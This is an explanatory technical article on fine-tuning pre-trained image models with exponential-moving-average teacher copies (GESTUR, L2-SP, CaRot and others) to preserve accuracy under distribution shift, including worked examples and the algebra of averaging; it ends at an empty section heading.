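# Exponential moving average teachers for fine-tuning without losing pre-trained generalisation

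## Fine-tuning, distribution shift and averaged copies of a model

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on data for a particular task. It usually improves the network on that task but often makes it worse on inputs that differ from the new training data. One proposed remedy is an exponential moving average (EMA) teacher, a second copy of the network. Its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes, are a running average of the first copy's weights, so they change more slowly. Some methods use the averaged copy only as the final model, while others also use it during training to keep the first copy from moving too far from it.

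Pre-training is the broad first stage. A developer trains a network on a very large and varied collection of data with a generic objective, such as matching pictures to captions, to produce pre-trained weights, written θ0. Someone who needs a classifier for seven kinds of object, including dogs and horses, then starts from θ0 instead of random numbers and continues training on labelled pictures of those objects. The usual method is gradient descent. For each small batch of examples, the training program computes which way to change each weight to reduce the error on that batch, then takes a small step in that direction.

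*Gradient Estimation for Unseen Domain Risk Minimization with Pre-Trained Models* (Lew, Son and Chang, 2023) introduces the problem with a classifier that is fine-tuned on labelled cartoons and sketches but will have to sort photographs. Cartoons and sketches are the source domains, the kinds of data available during fine-tuning. Photographs are an unseen domain, a kind of data used only for testing. The systematic difference between the two is a distribution shift. Although θ0 may already encode a good deal about photographs, gradient descent reduces the error only on cartoons and sketches, so it can take steps that help on those and hurt on photographs. Lew and colleagues call this a gradient bias towards the source domains.

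### Three pre-trained models

Three models recur in this literature, and they differ mainly in how broad their pre-training was. ResNet-50, an image network, had the narrowest pre-training. It was trained on ImageNet, which contains 1.28 million pictures that people had sorted into 1,000 classes.

The second is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that map their inputs into a common space. For a batch of N images with their N texts, training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. The trained model can classify images without fine-tuning, and a pre-trained model used this way is called a zero-shot model. The user writes a caption for each class,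 such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose caption is closest to the image. Zero-shot CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's labelled images.

The third, SWAG, had the largest training set. In *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) trained networks at Meta AI to predict the hashtags on 3.6 billion Instagram images, from a vocabulary of about 27,000. Hashtags are noisy labels (#repost doesn't describe the picture), but nobody has to be paid to write them.

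Pre-training on broad data makes a model more robust to distribution shift, but adapting the model to a particular dataset reduces that robustness. Radford and colleagues (2021) fitted a new ImageNet classifier on top of CLIP's frozen network. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven shifted test sets fell slightly, with drops of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) and 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found that partway through fine-tuning, models pre-trained on larger datasets did better under shift than their accuracy on unshifted data would predict. This advantage had vanished by the time training converged.

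### How fine-tuning distorts pre-trained features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known account of the loss. It divides a network into two parts. The feature extractor, which is everything except the last layer, turns an input into a list of numbers called features. The last layer combines the features into an answer. A new task usually needs a new last layer, which practitioners start from random numbers. They can then train only the last layer, which is called linear probing, or train all the weights at once, which is called full fine-tuning.

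Kumar and colleagues compared training only the last layer with fine-tuning the whole network on ten distribution shifts. Most of the runs used a ResNet-50 with various kinds of pre-training, and the ImageNet runs used CLIP. They chose learning rates by accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution and used the shifted data only for the final test. They also tried training the last layer first and then the whole network.

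| Method | Accuracy on data like the training data (%) | Average accuracy on ten shifted test sets (%) | Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| Last layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Last layer first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 |

Training only the last layer did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, were made to reproduce the original data closely, so there was little shift. The DomainNet sketch experiment is closest to the cartoon example and has the largest gap, 24 points. Unusually, full fine-tuning also did worse there on new sketches (84.5% against 89.4%), which Kumar and colleagues suggest may be because the training set had only about 20,000 pictures. Without DomainNet, the average gap under shift shrinks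 from about seven points to five.

Their explanation uses a simplified model in which the features are a linear function of the input. The prediction is v · Bx, where x is the input, B the feature extractor and v the last layer. The gradient for B is a combination of the training inputs, so B changes only in directions that those inputs span, and its response to any direction at right angles to them does not change. The last layer, however, adjusts to the changed features and applies to all inputs.

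A small linear example shows how full fine-tuning can damage good pre-trained features. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, the true answer is their sum, and the model predicts v(B · x). Pre-training has found the perfect feature, B = (1, 1), but the second coordinate is zero in every fine-tuning example. Training only the last layer from v = 0 ends at v = 1, which is right for all inputs. Full fine-tuning from the same start changes both v and the first entry of B, keeping the difference of their squares constant. It ends at about B = (1.27, 1) and v = 0.79, which gives zero training error because the first coordinate's weight is 1. However, the second coordinate's weight is 0.79 instead of 1. Training the last layer first helps because full fine-tuning then starts at v = 1, where there is no error to correct and the weights don't change.

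Kumar and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error under shift in this linear setting. The bound holds throughout fine-tuning, so early stopping does not avoid it. In real networks, they stopped full fine-tuning at whatever point did best on the shifted data, and it still averaged 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for training the last layer alone. A direct measurement of the features gave weaker support. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167, a modest difference in the predicted direction. They also reported that with poorer pre-trained features, full fine-tuning did better under shift, 71% to 66%.

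### What later work has confirmed and qualified

The basic pattern has held up. *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the premise that fine-tuning CLIP-type models improves performance on the new task but often reduces accuracy under distribution shift. The size of this loss, its cause and the best remedy have all become less clear.

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, fine-tuned models on one of eight shifted versions of ImageNet, tested them on the other seven, and repeated this for each version. A CLIP-type model pre-trained on two billion images lost 38.1 points on average with full fine-tuning and 2.0 when only the last layer was trained. Training the last layer before full fine-tuning reduced the loss only to 37.1. These losses are hard to explain by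 a randomly initialised last layer, because every model in this comparison started with a classifier already trained on ImageNet. A model with ordinary ImageNet pre-training gained 1.3 points. The loss also depended heavily on the training recipe, and switching to AdamW with a very small learning rate cut the 38.1 points to 4.8. An ImageNet ResNet-50 lost less with full fine-tuning (5.2 points) than with last-layer training alone (11.2).

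Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, doubted that fine-tuning damages the features at all, at least in a related problem. They fine-tuned classifiers on some of the classes the models could already recognise and tested them on the rest. In one example, accuracy on the absent classes fell from about 23% to about 3%. But when they ignored the last layer and assigned each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector, accuracy on the absent classes was higher than before fine-tuning. The damage was in the scale of the outputs, which had come to favour the classes in the training set, and adding a constant to the scores of the absent classes repaired most of it. These experiments tested missing classes, not a missing style of picture, so they leave the photograph problem open, but they show that a large drop in accuracy is poor evidence that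 the features have deteriorated.

Outside vision, the results of full fine-tuning are mixed. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) found that, for models of electrical brain recordings, full fine-tuning performed worse than a frozen network with a trained last layer in 28 of 109 conditions. Full fine-tuning did worse in 19 of 24 conditions for EEGPT but better in 19 of 25 for CBraMod. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion but does not try the remedies that would test this explanation.

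A new classifier sometimes works better on features from the middle of a network than on features from its final layers. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports this for vision transformers, a common type of image network, when the new data differed strongly from the pre-training data.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) goes beyond the linear setting to study how a network can learn a new feature without losing those it already has. In its idealised problem, pre-training has supplied all but one of the features that the task needs. The network starts with the known features in place and one spare unit close to zero. If the last layer trains very much faster than the layer below, the spare unit turns towards the missing feature while the old ones stay practically still, because small units change direction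 fastest. The number of examples required grows only in proportion to the size of the input, however many features the network already has. Training the last layer first and then the whole network leaves some error in this problem, because the last layer is fitted while a feature is missing and distorts its use of the others to compensate.

### Averaged copies

Freezing layers and staggering their speeds both limit how far the weights travel. Averaging lets one copy travel freely and keeps a second that lags behind. The first copy, trained directly by gradient descent, is the student; the second is the teacher. After each training step the program updates the teacher by the rule

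teacher = m × teacher + (1 − m) × student

where m, the decay, is the share of the old teacher kept at each update. Lew and colleagues set m to 0.999 throughout, so each step mixes in one part in a thousand of the student. Teacher and student both start with the pre-trained feature extractor. In their method the teacher also pulls on the student, which they call the task expert.

Weight averaging is much older than its use here. Gradient descent on small batches is noisy, so the weights move around a good solution without settling on it, and averaging many successive positions cancels much of this noise. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the practice to work by David Ruppert in 1988 and Boris Polyak in 1990, hence the name Polyak–Ruppert averaging. In this classical form, the average never influences training. Singh and colleagues used an EMA this way when they fine-tuned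 SWAG on ImageNet, and the EMA added 0.2 points to the accuracy of their best models.

Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, used the averaged model as a teacher during training. They studied semi-supervised learning, in which only a few training examples have labels. The student and teacher receive the same image with different random disturbances. The student is trained to reduce both its error on labelled images and the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, which can be computed for unlabelled images too. The teacher's weights are an EMA of the student's. On house-number images with only 250 labels, this Mean Teacher method had an error rate of 4.35%, against 27.77% for training on the labelled images alone and 9.69% for a variant in which the network served as its own teacher. With all 73,257 labels, Mean Teacher no longer had an advantage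 over that variant.

Tarvainen and Valpola used a decay of 0.99 early in training and 0.999 later, so that the poor early student weights would quickly drop out of the teacher's average. In fine-tuning, however, the first weights are the pre-trained weights θ0, which the teacher is meant to preserve.

A year later Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) proposed stochastic weight averaging in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. They kept the learning rate high, or raised and lowered it in cycles, so that the weights moved among good solutions, and took an equally weighted mean of the weights at points during this training. Ten further epochs (passes through the data) improved a ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 0.8 points, which they attributed to the averaged weights lying in a flatter region of the error surface. They wrote that an EMA performed about as well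 as no averaging in ordinary training with a falling learning rate. They tested on data like the training data, not under distribution shift.

Weight interpolation is the simplest kind of averaging aimed at shift. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tune as usual from θ0 to a new set of weights θ1 and then form

(1 − α) × θ0 + α × θ1

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is the pre-trained model and at α = 1 the fine-tuned one; they recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. Networks are not linear in their weights, and a mixture of two unrelated networks typically performs no better than a random one. Interpolation works here because θ1 grew out of θ0, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them.

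Interpolation happens once, after training, and the user chooses how much weight θ0 keeps. An EMA teacher averages the student's weights throughout training, so the share of θ0 in it shrinks with every step. If the decay is too close to 1, the teacher fails to learn the task, and if it is too low, the teacher becomes a delayed copy of the student, including its distortions. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues add that the teacher's influence on the student weakens as the two converge. The main question is whether a decay between these extremes lets the teacher learn the new task and keep the pre-trained model's generalisation.

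## How the student and its averaged teacher are linked during training

The decay sets how closely the teacher follows the student. Methods also differ in whether and how the teacher affects the student, and three arrangements are common. With averaging only, the teacher has no effect on the student. With a weight pull, every update also moves the student's weights a little towards the teacher's. With output matching, training penalises differences between the student's and teacher's outputs on the same input. In all three, the teacher's weights normally change only through the averaging rule.

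### Averaging only

With averaging only, the student trains exactly as it would in ordinary fine-tuning. Because the teacher does not affect the student, one training run can maintain several teachers with different decays, leaving the choice between them until the end. The drawback is that the teacher does not correct the student. If fine-tuning distorts the student's features, the distortion enters the average at a rate set by the decay.

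In Mean Teacher, an improvement in either the student or its averaged teacher helps the other. Tarvainen and Valpola also tested a variant without feedback from the average, in which the network served as its own teacher and they used the averaged weights only for evaluation. With few labels, this variant learned more slowly than Mean Teacher and began to overfit earlier. Its disadvantage disappeared when every training example had a label, as is usual in fine-tuning, so the experiment is only weak evidence that feedback from the teacher helps in fine-tuning.

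### Pulling the student's weights: GESTUR

GESTUR, the method of Lew and colleagues, is the main example of a weight pull. Ideally, the student would move towards the weights of the model that does best on the unseen domain. Those weights are unknown, so Lew and colleagues use the teacher's instead. They assume that a model with very broad pre-training already loosely approximates the ideal one, and that learning the task brings it closer. They call the direction from student to teacher an estimate of the "unobservable gradient" for the unseen domain, although it is the difference between two sets of weights and uses no data from that domain. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail when pre-training covered nothing like the unseen domain, as when a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet is applied to medical images.

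The procedure runs as follows.

1. Both feature extractors start as copies of θ0. Both last layers start from random numbers.
2. The training program draws a batch from the source domains and computes the task gradient g, the gradient of the student's error on that batch.
3. It subtracts the student's feature-extractor weights from the teacher's. The result points from the student to the teacher.
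4. It rescales this direction to the length λ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the feature extractor's part of g and λ is a constant.
5. It adds the rescaled direction to the feature extractor's part of g and halves the sum.
6. It updates the student's feature extractor with the result of step 5 and the student's last layer with its own unmodified gradient.
7. It updates all the teacher's weights, including the last layer, by the averaging rule with m = 0.999, and returns to step 2.

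After the last batch, Lew and colleagues discard the student and keep the teacher as the final model. Most of their runs lasted 5,000 batches, and those on DomainNet lasted 15,000. They tried λ at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 and chose by accuracy on held-out images from the source domains. With the chosen values, which lay between 0.01 and 0.1, the pull was at most a tenth as long as the task gradient. The last layer gets no pull because it has no pre-trained version to preserve.

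The signs in the printed algorithm need care. A gradient points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, and gradient descent therefore subtracts it. Lew and colleagues define g as the gradient of the error and then add the direction towards the teacher to it. An optimiser that subtracts this sum moves the student away from the teacher. The addition draws the copies together only if g stands for the descent direction, which is the negative of the gradient, and the program adds the combined step to the weights. That reading fits the stated aim of heading towards the ideal model. With g kept as the gradient of the error, the student's update is then

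student ← student + η × ½ × (−g + λ‖g‖ u)

where η is the learning rate and u is a vector of length 1 pointing from the student to the teacher. The same ambiguity affects a check in the paper's appendix. Lew and colleagues report that the direction towards the teacher resembles the true gradient of the error on the unseen domain. Taken literally, this would mean that a step towards the teacher raises the error there, so the check supports the method only if one of the two signs is reversed.

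A network with two weights is enough to illustrate one training step. The student starts at (1.0, 0) and the teacher at (0.6, 0.3). The task gradient is g = (−0.3, 0.4), λ is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.1.

- The gradient has length 0.5, and the descent direction −g is (0.3, −0.4).
- The direction from student to teacher is (−0.4, 0.3), which also has length 0.5. Rescaled to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, it becomes (−0.04, 0.03).
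- The sum is (0.26, −0.37) and half of it is (0.13, −0.185). Multiplying by the learning rate gives a step of (0.013, −0.0185), so the student moves to (1.013, −0.0185).
- The teacher's first weight becomes 0.999 × 0.6 + 0.001 × 1.013, and its second becomes 0.999 × 0.3 − 0.001 × 0.0185. The teacher is now at about (0.6004, 0.2997).

The distance between the student and the teacher grew from 0.5 to about 0.521, because the task gradient drove the student almost directly away from the teacher. Without the pull, the distance would have grown to about 0.524, so the pull cut the growth by roughly a tenth. With the signs as printed, the student would have gone to (1.017, −0.0215), further from the teacher than with no pull.

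Since λ is below 1, the pull can change the direction of the student's step but cannot reverse it. So with a small enough learning rate, each step of plain gradient descent still lowers the error on the current batch. Lew and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients, so their training differs a little from this arithmetic. Under Adam, a constant factor such as the ½ largely cancels out.

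At the first batch, the two feature extractors are still identical, so the difference between them has length zero and the program cannot rescale it. An implementation has to leave the pull out of that step. From the second batch onwards, the pull has its full length λ‖g‖, even though the gap is still tiny.

### A fixed anchor: L2-SP

An older kind of weight pull uses θ0 itself as the anchor. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, started from weight decay, a standard penalty that draws every weight towards zero. They argued that zero is a poor reference point in fine-tuning, because the pre-trained weights are a much better guess. Their penalty, L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point"), is

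(α/2) × ‖w − θ0‖² + (β/2) × ‖v‖²

Here w is the weights that the network shares with the pre-trained model, and v is the weights of any new layers, usually just the last one. New layers have no counterpart in θ0, so they receive ordinary weight decay. α and β set the strength of the penalties on w and v respectively. Li and colleagues chose both by cross-validation, selecting α separately for each task and always arriving at β = 0.01.

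The gradient of the first part is α(w − θ0), so it pulls the student straight back towards θ0, in proportion to the distance. This dependence on distance is the main difference from GESTUR. In the two-weight example, a fixed anchor at (0.6, 0.3) with α = 0.1 would exert a pull of (−0.04, 0.03) on the student at (1.0, 0), the same as GESTUR's. If the student then drifted to twice the distance from the anchor, the L2-SP pull would double while GESTUR's would not change. If the task gradient shrank to a tenth of its size, GESTUR's pull would shrink with it while L2-SP's would stay the same.

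L2-SP training ends where the task gradient balances the pull towards θ0, and the training error is usually higher than it could be. GESTUR has no such balance point, because its pull fades with the task gradient and its anchor follows the student. If the task gradient keeps pointing in one direction, the student and teacher can both end up far from θ0.

Li and colleagues wanted better results on a new task with little labelled data, such as telling 120 dog breeds apart. They were not trying to protect accuracy under distribution shift, and they tested on images of the same kind as the training images. They also tried more elaborate penalties. One, taken from elastic weight consolidation, a method for learning tasks in sequence, pulls harder on the weights that matter most to the original task. Another penalises absolute instead of squared differences, which encourages some weights to stay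 exactly at their pre-trained values, and a third does the same for whole groups of weights. They recommended the plain squared penalty as a baseline for comparing new methods.

### Matching the teacher's outputs

Output matching, which Mean Teacher uses, puts no direct constraint on the weights. It penalises differences between the student's and teacher's outputs, but training treats the teacher's output as a constant, so the penalty changes only the student. If the penalty is too strong, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's mistakes and cannot take in new information, a problem Tarvainen and Valpola call confirmation bias. Partly for this reason, they increased the penalty from zero over the first 80 epochs, since their teacher began with random weights. A fine-tuning teacher has useful knowledge from the start.

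Output matching allows the student to move far from its teacher in weights, because two networks with very different weights can give the same answers. Its penalty also applies only to the inputs in the training batches. In the cartoon example, the student must agree with the teacher about cartoons and sketches, but no term in the loss concerns photographs. A weight pull affects the network's response to every kind of input, including photographs, but GESTUR's pull and plain L2-SP do not distinguish weights that matter for photographs from those that do not.

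*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh et al., 2023) uses output matching to fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet. Its method, CaRot, aims for accuracy under distribution shift and for calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The student and teacher both start as complete copies of CLIP, and neither needs a randomly initialised last layer because the class captions serve as the classifier.

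As in CLIP's pre-training, the program compares all N images in a batch with all N captions. A softmax function turns the similarities for one image into probabilities that add up to 1, which express how likely each caption is to belong to that image. The program does the same for each caption over all the images. Student and teacher each produce both sets of probabilities, and the self-distillation loss, which trains the model to match an averaged copy of itself, is

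L_SD = (1/N) × Σ [KL(teacher ‖ student) for image i + KL(teacher ‖ student) for caption i]

with the sum running over the N pairs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities q lies from another set p. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the options and equals zero when the two sets are the same. Suppose the teacher gives an image's three candidate captions the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The divergence is about 0.17, and reducing it makes the student less confident in the first caption.

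The full objective is

L = L_MCL + 0.2 × L_OC + 1.5 × L_SD

L_MCL is a contrastive loss, the kind of image-caption matching loss used in CLIP's original training. Oh and colleagues weight each direction of matching by ½ in L_MCL and by 1.5 in the self-distillation term. Adding the two terms is equivalent to training the student on a target that is one quarter the true label and three quarters the teacher's prediction. In the example, if the first caption is correct, the combined loss is lowest when the student assigns it a probability of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.775, well below the 0.9 it assigned.

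A second regulariser, L_OC, does not involve the teacher. It equals ‖WᵀW − I‖², where W is the last-layer matrix of the student's image network and I is the identity matrix. It is zero when the columns of W have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Identical columns, which produce duplicate features, raise the penalty. Oh and colleagues derived an upper bound on the error under distribution shift that falls when the image features vary in many different directions and the model is well calibrated on its training distribution. L_OC is used to diversify the features, and self-distillation is used to improve calibration.

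Oh and colleagues update CaRot's teacher once every 500 training steps, or about 50 times in a run of 25,000 steps. The decay rises linearly over the first fifth of training to a final value of 0.9. At that value, CaRot's teacher changes more slowly than GESTUR's, because GESTUR applies its decay of 0.999 at every step. Over 500 steps, GESTUR's teacher keeps about 61% of its old weights, while CaRot's keeps 90%.

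Output matching can also use a fixed teacher. Li and Hoiem proposed this in 2017 for learning a sequence of tasks. Their method records the original network's outputs on the new training examples, then keeps the student's outputs close to them during fine-tuning. Oh and colleagues considered a frozen CLIP as the teacher but chose the moving average, citing its success in earlier work on self-supervised learning and regularisation.

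### Selective averaging and several kinds of input

The averaging rule passes whatever the student has learned to the teacher, whether or not it will be useful on other kinds of data. Lin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *GS-EMA*, tried to filter these updates. Their task was to outline aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in three-dimensional scans from four medical institutions. For each batch, they make a second version of the images by changing the geometry, brightness and noise to imitate scans from another hospital. They compute the student's gradient separately on the original and altered images. If the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees, one small step can reduce both errors, and they take this as a sign that the student is learning something common to both domains. They update the teacher only in that case.

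The description of GS-EMA and its printed algorithm give opposite conditions for updating the teacher. In the text, the teacher changes when the gradients agree, but in the algorithm it changes when their inner product is zero or negative, which is when they conflict. Only the condition in the text is consistent with the paper's argument.

Skipping teacher updates when gradients conflict delays domain-specific changes but does not keep them out of the teacher. The student still takes its step on a batch with conflicting gradients. The averaging rule uses the student's complete weights, not just its latest step, so the next permitted update passes the effects of that earlier step on to the teacher.

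*Modality-Balanced Collaborative Distillation for Multi-Modal Domain Generalization* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies models that take several kinds of input, such as video, sound and optical flow (how each part of the picture moves). The parts of the network that handle these inputs learn at different speeds. Wang and colleagues argue that a plain EMA built up early in training mainly reflects the faster parts, so the combined model underuses the slower ones. Their method, MBCD, changes the student's training in three ways.

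The first is to sometimes drop an input when the model is more confident with it than with the others. The program measures the model's average confidence when it uses each kind of input alone and compares the results. If the average is 0.8 for video and 0.5 for sound, video's ratio is 1.6. The program then omits video from that step with probability tanh(1.6 − 1), or about 54%, and always keeps sound. Because the ratio is based on confidence and not correctness, an input that makes the model confidently wrong may also be dropped.

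MBCD also encourages agreement between the gradients, an idea similar to the test in GS-EMA. Each single-input branch takes a trial step on its own error, and MBCD then computes the combined model's error using the trial weights. To a first approximation, this favours steps that reduce both errors.

The teacher predicts from all the inputs together, and KL terms in the loss train the student to match that prediction. One term applies to the student's combined prediction and one to each of its single-input branches. The audio-only branch therefore learns from a teacher that also uses visual input. The teacher's input encoders and combined last layer are moving averages of the student's. The single-input last layers are used only in training and are not averaged.

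### Which copy to deploy

Training produces two models, the student and the teacher, and usually only one is used afterwards. Lew and colleagues use the teacher because they designed it to approximate the ideal model for unseen domains. Either model can make predictions, but Tarvainen and Valpola also preferred the teacher, whose averaged weights they found more accurate after an initial period.

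*HCDG* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains networks to outline parts of the eye in retinal photographs and the prostate in MRI scans, then tests each network on images from a hospital that was absent from training. The teacher has a decay of 0.9995. The student and teacher both process a mildly altered and a strongly altered version of each training image, and the loss compares the student's prediction on each version with the teacher's prediction on the other. The paper uses the student's predictions in testing "for fair comparison" with other methods. The prostate networks started from scratch, so the teacher in those runs had no broad pre-training to protect. It was there to give the student a steadier target while the student learned to ignore changes in image style.

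Sometimes the student is the only sensible network to use after training. *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation* (2026) describes a system that learns to distinguish similar categories, such as bird species, with the help of text that is available only during training. A teacher and a student train at the same time, and a third set of weights is an EMA of the teacher's. This averaged teacher supplies the student's targets, because the raw teacher changes at every step and would make them unstable. Only the student is kept for use. Because the EMA averages the teacher's weights, it does not preserve the student's own starting point.

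The choice between deploying the student and the teacher matters most when the pull toward the teacher is weak. If the teacher only averages the student's weights, the student is an ordinary fine-tuned model, and deploying it would lose the whole benefit of averaging. If training also pulls the student's weights toward the teacher's or trains it to match the teacher's outputs, the teacher has some influence on the student, so either copy may be usable. Experiments are needed to show how large the difference is in practice.

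### What a second copy costs

Whichever copy survives, the deployed model is the same size and speed as an ordinary fine-tuned one. The extra costs fall during training.

The program has to store a second set of weights for the teacher. Fine-tuning with Adam already keeps about four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages that set the step size. A full teacher adds a fifth. For a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, the teacher takes up roughly 100 megabytes at 32-bit precision. For large models, the extra copy can be a serious burden on memory.

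The extra computing time depends on how the student and teacher are linked. Averaging needs only one multiplication and addition per weight at each update. A weight pull adds similar arithmetic to measure and rescale the gap between the two models' weights, and the teacher processes no images during training. Output matching takes longer because the teacher must process every batch. No gradient passes through the teacher, so this adds only a forward pass, which is roughly a third of the work of the student's own step. CaRot updates its teacher rarely, which slightly reduces the averaging work but doesn't reduce the number of forward passes.

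*TIPSv2* (2026), a method for pre-training image-text models, averages only the head, a small network on top of the main one, and lets the teacher share the student's main network. This saved memory and time while keeping most of the benefit of averaging the whole network. Sharing the main network would not suit a method like GESTUR, which uses the teacher to preserve the pre-trained knowledge held there.

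*CoTBox-TTT* (2025) adapts, during use, a model that answers questions about medical images. It freezes the network and trains only soft prompts, which are short sequences of adjustable numbers that accompany the input. The teacher is an EMA of the prompts alone, so it shares the student's network and takes up almost no extra memory. This does not save running time, because the teacher still has to generate its own answers for the student to learn from, once for the full image and once for a cropped version.

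## What the algebra of an exponential average says about memory and pull

The averaging rule is simple enough to solve exactly, and the solution gives the share of the pre-trained weights that an EMA teacher still contains after any number of steps. Let S(k) be the student's weights after step k, with S(0) = θ0, and let T(t) be the teacher's weights after step t. The rule gives

T(1) = m θ0 + (1 − m) S(1)

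T(2) = m² θ0 + (1 − m) m S(1) + (1 − m) S(2)

and, continuing in the same way,

T(t) = m^t θ0 + (1 − m) × Σ m^(t−k) S(k), with k running from 1 to t.

The teacher is therefore a weighted mean of every version of the student so far, with weights that add up to 1. A version's weight depends only on its age and shrinks by the factor m with each step. The formula holds whether or not the teacher affects the student, because S(k) stands for the path the student actually took.

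### How much of θ0 is left

After t steps with decay m, the pre-trained weights' share of the teacher is m^t. With GESTUR's decay of 0.999, that share is 0.67% after a 5,000-step run and about 3 × 10⁻⁷ after the 15,000 steps used for DomainNet. Its half-life is ln 2 / (−ln m), or about 693 steps. The random initial weights in the teacher's last layer fade at the same rate, which is an advantage there.

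A share of 0.67% does not mean that the teacher has lost 99.33% of what pre-training put into the network, because every version of the student also started from θ0. Let u(j) = S(j) − S(j−1) be the student's movement at step j. Substituting this into the formula gives

T(t) = θ0 + Σ (1 − m^(t−j+1)) u(j), with j running from 1 to t.

In this form, the teacher is θ0 plus all the student's movements, with the recent ones scaled down. With m = 0.999, the teacher includes 0.1% of the latest movement, half of one from about 700 steps ago, and 99.3% of one from 5,000 steps ago. If the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning distort the features and later steps do not undo the distortion, the teacher at the end of a 5,000-step run contains nearly all of it.

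Subtracting the teacher from the student gives the teacher-student gap:

S(t) − T(t) = Σ m^(t−j+1) u(j)

The gap between the teacher and the student is a weighted sum of the student's past updates, with smaller weights on older ones. Updates from several thousand steps ago have almost no effect on it.

### A delayed copy of the student

Suppose the student moves by the same amount d at every step. The gap between teacher and student then grows towards m/(1 − m) × d, which is 999d for m = 0.999. It reaches 632d after 1,000 steps and 992d after 5,000. The final teacher of a 5,000-step run therefore has the weights the student had at about step 4,000, and the final teacher of a 15,000-step run has those from about step 14,000.

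A real student's weights also jitter, because each batch pushes them in a slightly different direction. If the jitter were independent from step to step, an EMA with m = 0.999 would shrink it to about 2% of its original size. An EMA teacher is thus mainly a delayed and smoothed student. It is closer to θ0 than the student only to the extent that the student was closer a thousand steps earlier.

An EMA would need a decay of about 0.99986 to leave θ0 a share of one half after 5,000 steps, the same share that the weight interpolation of Wortsman and colleagues gives it by default. If the student moved steadily, this teacher would end the run only 28% as far from θ0 as the student.

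### Decay, batch size and update frequency

The share m^t depends on the number of updates, not on the number of images. A decay chosen for one batch size therefore means something different at another. Suppose a developer makes each batch κ times larger, so that one step does the work of κ old steps. Over those κ steps, the old teacher would have kept m^κ of its weights. The new decay should therefore be

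m_new = m^κ

Busbridge and colleagues proposed this rule in *How to Scale Your EMA* (2023) and tested it across several architectures, optimisers and kinds of data. For a batch eight times larger, the rule lowers a decay of 0.999 to about 0.992. The larger batch covers the same data in 625 steps instead of 5,000, so if the decay stays at 0.999, θ0 ends with a weight of 54% in the teacher instead of 0.67%.

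The rule assumes that the student moves little within the κ steps and follows nearly the same path at both batch sizes, so the learning rate has to change too. When the teacher helps train the student, an error in the average would also alter the student's path, which could make the rule fail. Busbridge and colleagues found that the rule still worked in this case. They used it to train BYOL, in which a network learns from unlabelled images by predicting the outputs of its own averaged copy, at batch sizes of up to 24,576 without loss of performance.

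Lew and colleagues used the same decay for every model, but trained ResNet-50 with batches of 32 and SWAG with batches of 16. The SWAG teacher's half-life therefore covers half as many images as the ResNet-50 teacher's, which complicates comparisons between the pre-trained models. Matching the two half-lives in images would require a decay of 0.9995 for SWAG.

A teacher updated with decay m once every n steps has the same long-run memory as one updated with decay m^(1/n) at every step. CaRot's final setting, 0.9 once every 500 steps, corresponds to about 0.99979 per step. Its half-life is about 3,300 steps, and its teacher lags a steadily moving student by 4,500 to 5,000 steps. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report that CaRot's teacher collapses onto the student when it is updated at every step without careful tuning. This is expected if the decay stays at 0.9, because the half-life is then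 under seven steps. Raising the decay to about 0.99979 would restore the longer memory.

Memory can also be measured in passes through the training data. Wang and Aitchison (2025), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, describe the weights learned by AdamW, a common optimiser, as an exponential average of its recent updates. They found that the best timescale for this average, in passes through the data, stays roughly constant as the model and dataset grow. Their result concerns weight decay, so it is only a hint that a single teacher decay such as 0.999 will not suit datasets of very different sizes.

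### The Beta moving average

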